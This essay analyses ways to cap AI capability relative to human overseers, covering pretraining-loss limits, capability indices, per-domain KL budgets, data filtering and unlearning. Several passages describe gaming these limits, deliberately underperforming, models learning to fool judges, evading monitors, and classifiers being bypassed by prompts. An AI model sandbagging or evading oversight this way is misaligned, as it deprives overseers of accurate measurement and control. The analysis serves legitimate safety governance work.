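Management offers plenty of people for comparison but hardly any repeated trials. Two managers almost never face the same decision in the same market, and a good decision can still turn out badly. If a major decision takes two years to show results, a 40-year career provides 20 results. Even if each were as clear as a win or a loss in a game, they would determine a rating only to within about 150 Elo points either way.

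## Halting training at a measured capability limit

Chess programmers could set a program's strength because they had records of human play at every level. A developer without such records could still try to keep an AI's margin over humans from growing by not making models stronger once some measure of ability reaches a limit. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic publicly discussed which measure to use. Candidates include pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and a capability index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks.

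### What pretraining loss measures

Developers train a language model in two main stages. During *pretraining*, it learns to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve problems, write code and answer helpfully. Pretraining loss, which measures the model's error in predicting tokens, depends only on the first stage.

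Raschka (2026) explains the loss calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* with the example sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the words "I really like" and records the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The tester does this for every token in a text that the model hasn't trained on, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. If a model gives four tokens probabilities of 90%, 50%, 50% and 10%, its loss is (0.11 + 0.69 + 0.69 + 2.30) / 4, or 0.95.

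Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so researchers also call the loss log-perplexity. A loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, which means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

Loss is closely related to KL divergence:

loss = H + D(writers‖model)

H is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove, and D is the KL divergence from the people who wrote the text to the model. A KL budget caps how far a system can diverge from people. A limit on loss does the opposite by stopping a model from getting too good at predicting what people write. The reason for this limit is that a model has to learn a great deal about the world to predict text very well.

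A model with a lower loss can still give fewer right answers. Suppose one model gives the correct token a 40% probability every time, and every other token less. Its top choice is always right, and its loss is 0.92. Another model gives the correct token 90% in three cases out of four, but in the fourth it gives the correct token 30% and a wrong one 60%. Its loss is 0.38, although its top choice is wrong a quarter of the time. Even so, Raschka finds that loss tracks how capable models seem in practice surprisingly well.

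### How a capability index works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built an index with a method similar to item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different tests. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows the curve

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how steeply scores rise with capability. This is Elo's curve again, with the benchmark as the opponent. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 3, GPT-4o, whose capability is 1.77, should score 33%. GPT-5, at 2.65, should score 88%.

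A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best match the known results. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' results link the benchmarks they were tested on.

The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. The predictions stay the same if you add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve every α. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. Epoch AI, the research organization where several of them work, publishes a rescaled version on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150. Those models score 1.81 and 2.65 on the original scale, so one unit on the original scale is about 24 points on Epoch AI's.

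The index becomes unreliable when models get nearly everything right. On a benchmark with an α of 1, a rise in score from 50% to 51% implies a gain of 0.04 units, but a rise from 98% to 99% implies 0.70, most of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A limit on the index therefore needs benchmarks that the best models still often fail. New benchmarks are hard enough, but few models have done well on them, and Ho and colleagues think the method probably overestimates their difficulty.

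### OpenAI's proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed basing shared safety standards partly on loss. The November essay included OpenAI's measurements for 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measures loss on a fixed sample of its own code kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of the losses as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

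Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Developers could then set the next limit.

Pachocki also expects further transformative capabilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, without knowing what they will be, and warns that developers may not be testing for them. By then, current auditing methods will probably work less well, and models will probably be better at recognizing tests.

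Models could reach that range soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old pace and less than five months at the new one.

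The data may exaggerate the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the acceleration. A test on code may also overstate the ability of newer models, because they may have trained on more code.

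The capability index accelerated at a different time. According to Epoch AI, the best score began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and models that reason at length. OpenAI's loss was barely falling then, so a limit on loss would have given no warning of the acceleration.

Pachocki's essay admits four problems, according to Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*:

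- Loss is hard to compare between companies.
- A given loss doesn't correspond to any particular ability that a developer could test for and act on.
- Loss leaves out progress made after pretraining.
- Nobody knows the lowest loss that a model could reach, which is H in the formula above.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Progress after pretraining is large. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's reply to OpenAI, compares models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's own version of the capability index. The table shows Kaplan's figures, as listed by the Japanese news page *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), next to Epoch AI's public scores.

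| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 | 134 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 142 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 to 130 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

o1 has the same loss as GPT-4o but scores 15.5 points higher on Anthropic's index. A rule against any loss below 0.90 would have allowed o3 and forbidden GPT-4.5, even though o3 scores 12 points higher. The two indices differ by no more than about three points, so the pattern doesn't depend on Anthropic's choice of benchmarks. (Epoch AI lists Claude 3.6 Sonnet as the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.)

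The gap is wider over a longer period. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Epoch AI scores them at 126 and 152 on its capabilities index. That difference corresponds to tasks nearly 60 times as long, according to Ho and colleagues' formula for converting index scores into METR's time horizons.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how fast ability grows when loss stays the same. The study covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the loss of each underlying pretrained model and fitted a line that predicts the Epoch AI score from the loss and the release date. At a constant loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half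 of their progress would have continued under a cap. The result was much the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other text, which suggests that OpenAI's use of code is not a serious flaw.

At 6.9 points a year, models under a cap on loss would take 2.9 years instead of 1.5 to gain 20 points, the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. The cap would therefore still allow about half the usual rate of progress. The 6.9-point estimate comes from a period without a cap, though, and Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to the leading companies' closed models. If a cap made developers put more of their effort into reinforcement learning, models would probably improve faster than this.

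Kaplan expects that shift and warns that it "may be a more dangerous path", as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Some experimental evidence supports his warning. Reinforcement learning trains a model to increase a proxy reward, and in the debate experiments at Google DeepMind it taught a model to fool its judge. Training on prediction encourages this less, because the model's score depends on matching text that somebody has already written.

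Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, raise the further possibility that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then find ways to build more capable AIs without breaking the limit on loss.

### Different tokens and deliberate tricks

Companies also split text into tokens in different ways, which changes the loss per token. David Manheim, posting as Davidmanheim (2026), points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss of 900 nats. If one company splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other splits it into 1,300, the first model's loss is 0.90 per token and the second's is 0.69, which is in the range that Pachocki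 warns about.

Testers can correct for this by measuring loss per character instead of per token, and OpenAI researchers replied that the adjustment was easy. Part of Manheim's complaint is that it's unfair for a company to propose a common rule and leave its competitors to explain why the rule needs adjusting. The companies would also have to share a test. Each now measures loss on its own code, so only the trends are comparable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble a shared dataset fairly easily.

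Deliberate tricks are harder to rule out. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that gives zero probability to every token containing the letter Z, so its loss is infinite on any text that has one. A less obvious version would also work. If one token in 1,000 contains a Z, and the model gives each of those a probability of about 1 in 10⁴⁴, its loss rises by 0.10. A model whose loss would otherwise be 0.68 then has a measured loss of 0.78, but it is just as useful for any task that doesn't need the letter Z.

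Auditors could look for such tricks by reading the training code and data, or by training the model briefly to recover what the developer had hidden. Some cases would still be unclear. For example, a company might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, which could worsen its ordinary loss without any intent to cheat. In a comment on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman says that a company could easily worsen its loss while barely affecting the abilities it cares about. Manheim replies that most other measures would be easier to game.

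The capability index is easier to game in one respect, because a developer who wants a low score only has to make the model give wrong answers. But it includes progress from reinforcement learning, which makes it the better of the two for limiting a margin.

### Progress that waits behind the limit

A limit on models doesn't stop research into better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call the result an *overhang*, a stock of improvements that a company has found but not used. Suppose companies respect a limit of 0.70 for two years and meanwhile discover how to reach 0.60. If one of them then breaks the agreement, or someone steals the methods, the next training run could go straight to 0.60. Overseers would face a sudden jump in ability. Without the limit, they would have had some experience with the models in between.

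Larsen and colleagues still think the proposal is good on balance. A delay gives people more time even if some of the progress returns later, and developers might lift the limit gradually or never. They would prefer a rule that also restricted research on pretraining methods.

Another approach limits the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define which work should count toward the limit. They would rather include some harmless work than leave out work that speeds up AI progress, because companies will relabel their work as whatever the rule leaves out. This approach leaves a smaller research overhang, but it controls how fast ability grows and not where it stops, so a developer who wanted a small margin would still need to measure it and decide when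 to halt.

### What Anthropic would measure instead

Kaplan doesn't reject loss as a measure, and published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply. According to oaoage, Kaplan proposes tracking models' overall capability together with their ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic would share data with OpenAI and other developers. An earlier page, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, also proposes reporting the share of the company's AI research done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

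The ability to evade monitoring is the most useful of these for setting a tolerable margin, because measuring it compares a model directly with its overseers. If a monitor catches 99% of one model's attempts to hide a fault but only 80% of the next model's, the developer has a reason to stop training, regardless of how the training loss changed. However, Kaplan describes the evidence as preliminary and says that no reliable science of alignment exists yet.

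Someone also has to check the measurements. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its top models in September 2026, so a company can halt when it wants to. But Sam Altman and Greg Brockman named no outside verifier in their essay describing the pause. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems, and in one such assessment METR has already examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help competitors. If an auditor checked whether a company had crossed a limit, outsiders would probably have to take the auditor's word in the same way.

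### No mark for human level

Neither loss nor the index measures capability relative to humans. A loss of 0.76 doesn't show whether a model is better or worse than an engineer at designing a bridge. An index score of 150 means a model does about as well as GPT-5 on the benchmarks. If GPT-5's margin over its overseers is already too large at some task, a limit of 150 is too high.

*Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) explains one attempt to calculate from a model's loss how long its writing could pass for a person's. Loss is the unpredictability of human text, H, plus the KL divergence, which determines how quickly an ideal judge could tell the model's writing from a person's. If a model's loss is 0.76 nats per token and H is 0.66, the divergence is 0.10. An ideal judge reading something a person wrote would then need about 30 tokens, on average, to reach odds of twenty to one that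 the model didn't write it. If H is 0.75, the judge would need about 300 tokens. Because nobody knows H, the same loss is compatible with either result.

Passing for a person is also a poor test of ability, because a system can do research well without writing a whole paper exactly as a person would. In January 2024 Liu estimated that scaling a GPT model until it wrote human-like scientific papers would cost about 200 years of the world's economic output. Less than three years later, OpenAI's models were producing groundbreaking mathematics.

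The human scores that the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added to the index are rough because they depend on so few results. An overseer's score also combines many skills, while oversight may depend on one of them. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark.

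Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A developer therefore can't work out in advance what loss, or what index score, will give a small margin. The developer could instead test whether overseers can still supervise an existing model, for instance with planted errors, and if they can, use that model's score as the limit for later models. The limit would then be a proxy for a measured margin. It would need to cover scores after reinforcement learning, and the developer would have to repeat the oversight test whenever the training method changed.

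### Test scores as lower bounds

A test score shows what a model did with a particular prompt, set of tools and amount of time. Finding the conditions that bring out a model's best performance is called *elicitation*. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) presents separate predictions for low and high elicitation on tests of software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research. The two levels differ in how much work went into the prompts, the tools and the *scaffold*, the software that lets a model act in steps.

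A model's score is a lower bound on its ability. Suppose the limit is 150, and a developer releases a new model that scores 146 with a simple scaffold. Three months later, a customer builds a better scaffold that raises the model's score to 153, putting it over the limit without any further training. Models may also score below their ability for reasons that testers don't notice.

Limits make this problem worse. A company usually looks for the prompts and tools that give its model the highest score, because a high score attracts customers. Under a limit, a higher score might force it to stop training, so it has a reason to look less hard. Outside testers with enough time and access could do this search instead, though customers may still find methods the testers missed. A developer could also leave room for error by halting below the limit. If better scaffolds have typically added six points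 after release, a developer with a limit of 150 would halt at a measured 144.

Loss has an advantage here. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI notes that letting a model reason before answering doesn't lower its loss, and since the tester only reads off probabilities, there is no scaffold to improve. But for the same reason, a limit on loss misses anything a model gains from better tools or more time to think.

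A lower bound on a model's capability can show that its margin over humans is too large, but not that it is small. One good performance proves that the model can do something. If it fails to slip any of 300 planted faults past a reviewer, however, the reviewer may be good enough, or the testers may not have found the prompt that produces the model's best performance.

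## Whether a margin set in one domain holds in others

The fourth premise is that a margin set in one domain stays about the same in others. A quantilizer's q, a KL budget and a limit on a capability index each apply one number to everything a system does. But AI systems don't have the same strengths and weaknesses as people, so one number might not be enough.

### Uneven abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI models with a well-educated adult on ten abilities, taken from a theory that psychologists use to design intelligence tests. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a model gets all 10 if it matches the adult.

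| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 averages 5.7 points out of 10, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. The scale stops at human level. OpenAI's models have since begun producing groundbreaking mathematics, but they would still get only 10 points for it.

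An average can therefore hide a very large margin. Suppose a system is half as good as an educated adult at nine abilities and five times as good at the tenth. Its average is 95% of the adult's level, or 55% if scores are capped at human level. Both figures make the system look weaker than a person, but anyone overseeing it in its best domain has to oversee a system five times as good as an educated adult.

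Newer work measures each ability separately. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing people and AI systems on ten mental faculties and reporting how each system ranks among the people on each one. Its strictest standard is to match or beat the best person in the sample on every faculty. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight abilities for several AI systems. Language, social understanding and memory for facts were among the strongest, while planning and object permanence (knowing that hidden things still exist) were among the weakest.

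The systems in that study differed in overall level, but their profiles had much the same shape. This is mildly encouraging, because if the shape never changed, a developer could measure one ability and estimate the rest. But performance can vary within a broad ability. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes "pockets" of high competence and "holes" of high error, often on tasks that look alike. It cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that seemed similar.

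### Domains where people differ more

Even if an AI followed the same rule in every domain, its margin would depend on how much people's results vary. For example, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks at random from the best 1% of human work. That work is barely better than the average where everyone does about equally well, but far better where a few people achieve most of the results.

Suppose results are *lognormal*, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, with standard deviation σ. The best fraction q of the work is then better than the average by a factor of

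Φ(σ − z) / q

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and z is the point with a share q above it. For q = 0.01, z is 2.33.

| σ | Range of the middle two-thirds of people | Best 1% compared with the average | q that gives 1.3 times the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Within about 10% of the median | 1.3 times | 0.01 |
| 1 | Within a factor of 2.7 of the median | 9 times | 0.73 |
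| 2 | Within a factor of 7.4 of the median | 37 times | 0.77 |

The first row might describe how quickly experienced couriers drive the same route, and the last how much money founders make from their companies. A developer who tested q = 0.01 on couriers would see a 30% lead and might reasonably call it small. The same setting would make the AI 37 times as good as the average founder. To get a 30% lead over founders, the developer would have to let the AI choose from the best 77% of human work, which excludes little more than the failures.

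The quantilizer with q = 0.01 is 4.61 nats from human behaviour in all three rows, so a KL budget would not reveal the difference. But an overseer of average skill would find it easy to keep up with the AI in the first row and very hard in the last. The calculation assumes that the score puts work in the correct order, and an AI with a less accurate score would gain less.

### One budget for many prompts

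A KL penalty usually applies to the average divergence over all the prompts in training. If a developer caps that average at 0.5 nats, the system can still diverge from its reference by 50 nats (0.5/0.01) on 1% of prompts, as long as it stays identical to the reference on the other 99%.

For scores that follow a bell curve, the limit of √(2K) standard deviations then allows much larger gains in a narrow domain.

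| Domain's share of prompts | KL allowed in the domain (nats) | Largest gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10% | 5 | 3.2 |
| 1% | 50 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 32 |

These are upper limits, but training tends to concentrate the change in the tasks it rewards. If a developer rewards only correct programs, using some of the allowed change on poetry would not increase the reward.

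A tester could easily miss the change. A random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of including none from a domain that makes up 0.1% of all prompts. Averaging test scores can also hide the change, since a 40-point jump on one of 40 equally weighted tests raises the average by only 1 point.

The developer could cap the divergence on each prompt instead of capping the average across prompts. That would prevent the system from concentrating its divergence in one domain, but its margin would still be much larger in domains where human results vary more.

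### Training in one domain improves others

An AI's ability can also grow in domains where nobody trained it. For *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues trained two versions of an open 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems alone. One learned to imitate a larger model's correct solutions, and the other was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers. The table shows scores in per cent.

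| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

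Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the programming score by 11 points and the planning score by 55, which is more than the gain in mathematics. Some of this may reflect better formatting rather than new ability, because the original model had only learned to predict text, and such models often lose marks by not answering in the form a test requires. Still, a developer who watched only the mathematics score would have missed large changes elsewhere.

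The amount of transfer is hard to predict. Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 reasoning models from other developers, and for most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains had not carried over to other domains. Gains transferred more in models trained by reinforcement learning than in models trained by imitation, whatever the models' size or design.

The version trained by reinforcement learning also stayed much closer to the original model in KL divergence, on mathematics and on other tasks, even though it improved in more domains. A developer who wanted to limit gains to one domain and compared the two methods by KL alone would have chosen the one whose gains spread further.

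KL divergence may be better at predicting what a model loses. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al., 2025) found that a model's divergence from its original, measured only on the new task, predicts how much worse it becomes at old ones. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) tested the same idea on other models and tasks and found a correlation of only 0.52, or about 27% of the variation. Some models with a larger divergence forgot less. Developers can't use either result to predict how much a model will gain in a domain it hasn't trained on, and that gain determines whether a margin set in one domain holds in others.

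#### Cybersecurity without cybersecurity training

In *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), Anthropic reports a leak of this kind in a model it sells. Anthropic says it deliberately avoided training the model on cybersecurity tasks, as it had with the previous version, Opus 4.8. The new model still became much better at them, which Anthropic attributes to greater general ability. The test results are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which also covers the more powerful Claude Mythos 5.

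| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source targets on which the model made some progress | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source targets on which it took full control | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Attempts that produced a working Firefox exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

These tests have no human baseline, so they don't show how large the margin is. But the people who defend software presumably did not become six times as good between the two versions, so the margin over them must have grown.

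Capability carried over unevenly even within cybersecurity. Opus 5 almost matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them. Withholding the training may have helped limit its ability to exploit flaws, but the two models differ in other ways, so the comparison can't establish this. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated company networks and found it about as capable as Mythos 5.

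The institute has noticed the same pattern at other companies. After testing OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it concluded that skill at cyberattacks increasingly comes as a by-product of better programming and more autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

### A separate limit for each domain

A developer could give each domain its own limit by sorting prompts by domain, measuring how much human results vary in each, and setting the KL budgets accordingly. To keep the gain to at most 5 marks, for example, the developer would set a budget of 0.125 nats where human scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 marks, and 0.005 nats where the standard deviation is 50. But a KL budget doesn't limit the gain in domains where human results are lognormal, because lognormal distributions are heavy-tailed, and a limit matters most in those domains.

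When training in one domain also improves another, a limit on one can force a developer to give up gains in the other. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the score of Huan and colleagues' model by 42.7 points in competition mathematics and 10.9 points in programming. Suppose its developer had been willing to let programming improve by only 5 points. If the two scores had risen in proportion, the developer would have had to stop once mathematics had improved by about 20 points, giving up more than half of the gain in a domain that may have been harmless. With many domains, the first to reach its limit stops progress in all the domains that affect it.

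A developer can avoid this by limiting what a system does instead of what it can do. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic describes the two models as about equally capable, except where classifiers (programs that detect risky requests) intervene and Fable 5 scores about as well as the older, weaker Opus 4.8. This is a working example of a separate limit for each domain, with an older model's performance as the upper bound.

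Classifiers hinder people with legitimate requests. Anthropic expects the cybersecurity classifiers on Opus 5 to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5, partly because they let users look for flaws in source code. Classifiers also leave the ability in the model, which is a larger problem for the margin. Anyone who steals the model can run it without them, and people with only ordinary access can often get round such defences with a clever prompt.

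### Filtering the training data

A model can't easily learn a subject that its training data doesn't cover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used this to keep models ignorant of biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the data and some on filtered data. The filter worked in two stages:

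1. A program searched every document for terms from a list. More than 90% of documents had too few of them to need further checks.
2. A small language model read the rest and removed those that covered the dangerous material.

The stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document the first stage flagged, about 8% to 9% of the total. The second stage took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

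On questions where the model had to judge each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. But the questions tested only factual knowledge, and the unfiltered model was fairly weak, because the researchers stopped training when it reached about 50% on a multiple-choice test.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with other safeguards could withstand. But that is only about 0.06% as much text as the original training used, and each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. A company or a government could afford to continue for much longer.

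The filtered models also did well when the researchers included a passage with the answer in the prompt, so they could use dangerous information they had never learned.

#### Removing words instead of documents

A more precise filter works on single tokens, so a model can learn from the rest of a document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this with medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They tried to remove medical knowledge but keep biology, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

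For the largest model, filtering tokens had the same effect on medical text as cutting training compute by a factor of 7,000. Filtering whole documents had the same effect as cutting it by a factor of about 30. The model with filtered tokens scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It was slightly worse at biology and no worse at other subjects. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models, which is encouraging because the largest model in the study was tiny by current standards.

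In terms of the limits that OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed, this filter raises a model's pretraining loss in one domain and leaves it almost unchanged elsewhere. Rathi and Radford varied the filter's strictness so that it removed between 3% and 50% of tokens, and the loss on medical text rose as it removed more. A developer might be able to set a chosen level of ability this way, but Rathi and Radford didn't try to. Their main models ended up knowing almost no medicine, far less than a model slightly better than a doctor would know.

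Filtering has also had a less durable result. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* assessed the method on models that work with proteins. Filtering removed the targeted ability and left others largely intact, but the institute warns that this effect may not survive fine-tuning.

Filtering training data probably works better for subjects that depend on particular facts than for general skills. A filter can find documents about a virus by their distinctive words, but persuasive writing has no such vocabulary, since it includes advertisements, sermons, legal arguments and love letters. Filtering may also remove skills a developer wants to keep. Opus 5's skill at finding flaws in software grew along with its skill at writing software, so a developer might have to filter out much of the writing skill to remove the flaw-finding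 skill.

### Unlearning after training

*Unlearning* means training a finished model to lose a particular ability. It is much cheaper than filtering because it doesn't require retraining the model from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues tested an unlearning method called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing when the dangerous subject comes up. Before any attack, it suppressed the knowledge about as well as filtering did, and it had similarly small effects on the model's performance in other subjects.

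Circuit breaking was much less durable than filtering. It quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on encyclopedia text unrelated to the dangerous subject. The same kind of fine-tuning did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models. A developer who relied on unlearning could therefore undo it by accident in the next round of training, and the margin would grow again.

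Rathi and Radford compared token filtering with RMU, another unlearning method. The largest model needed one-thirteenth as many tokens of medical text to recover its knowledge after RMU as after filtering. Fine-tuning also restored the knowledge more easily in larger models, relative to the computation used to train them, and RMU weakened faster with model size than filtering did. Rathi and Radford conclude from earlier research that removing an ability is extremely hard once a model has acquired it.

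Filtering and circuit breaking work better together. When O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to a filtered model, the model could no longer make good use of dangerous passages in its prompt. But no combination they tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied such passages.

### Companies that weakened a model on purpose

At least two companies have announced that they made a model weaker in one field. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it wrote that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cybersecurity abilities during training. It also said these abilities were weaker than those of Claude Mythos Preview, which it had released only to a limited group. But Opus 4.7 was also less capable in general, so we can't tell from this comparison how much those efforts contributed.

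In October the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced that it had reduced the ability of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to carry out cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, the files that let other developers run and modify it, by 4 November. Once the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can try to restore the ability by fine-tuning the model, so the reduction must be able to withstand fine-tuning.

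These announcements are evidence that companies are willing to give up some ability in one domain while they compete in the rest. But both companies were trying to make their models less useful to attackers, for which lower ability is always better, rather than to keep them slightly better than people. Keeping a small margin is harder because the developer has to avoid removing too much ability as well as too little.

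### Domains that nobody listed

All of these remedies require someone to name the domain first. A filter needs a description of what to remove, an unlearning method needs examples of it, and a limit on test scores needs a test. Hendrycks and colleagues' list of ten abilities is broad and backed by more than a century of research, but it doesn't include persuasion, and they deliberately left out specialized professional skills. A developer who set a limit for each of the ten would still have no limit on an AI's ability to persuade its overseer to approve bad work.

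A budget for "everything else" would not solve this, because it would again limit only an average, and the system could use all of it on one small unlisted domain. Capping each prompt separately would cover unlisted domains, but the developer couldn't tell what margin the cap allowed in a domain where nobody had measured how much people vary.

Limits on the listed domains give some protection if abilities rise together, as the similar profiles of current AI systems suggest. But a single ability can still jump. Anthropic rates Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had released earlier. On ARC-AGI 3, a test of solving unfamiliar problems, Opus 5 scored three times as high as the next-best model. A developer who compared only the two models' overall ability would have had no reason to expect that jump.

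## What more computation, tools and copies do to the margin

The limits described so far mostly apply to a model, but people use a system that also includes the computation the model spends on each task, its tools, and any other copies working with it. All of these can change after training, so the system's margin can grow while the model stays the same.

### Search and thinking time

Board games give the clearest measurements. Jones's *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) studied programs that play Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Ten times as much computation in training added about 500 Elo points. A program could make up for a tenfold cut in training by using about 15 times as much computation during play. Since 15 times is 3.9 doublings, each doubling during play adds about 130 points, enough to win about two games in three. The gains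 from extra computation during play eventually flatten out.

Search can account for nearly all of a program's margin over humans. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, reports that the final model of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, was rated 3,055 without search, about level with the best human players, and 5,185 with it. A tester could therefore measure a margin of about zero or about 2,000 points for the same model, depending on whether it used search.

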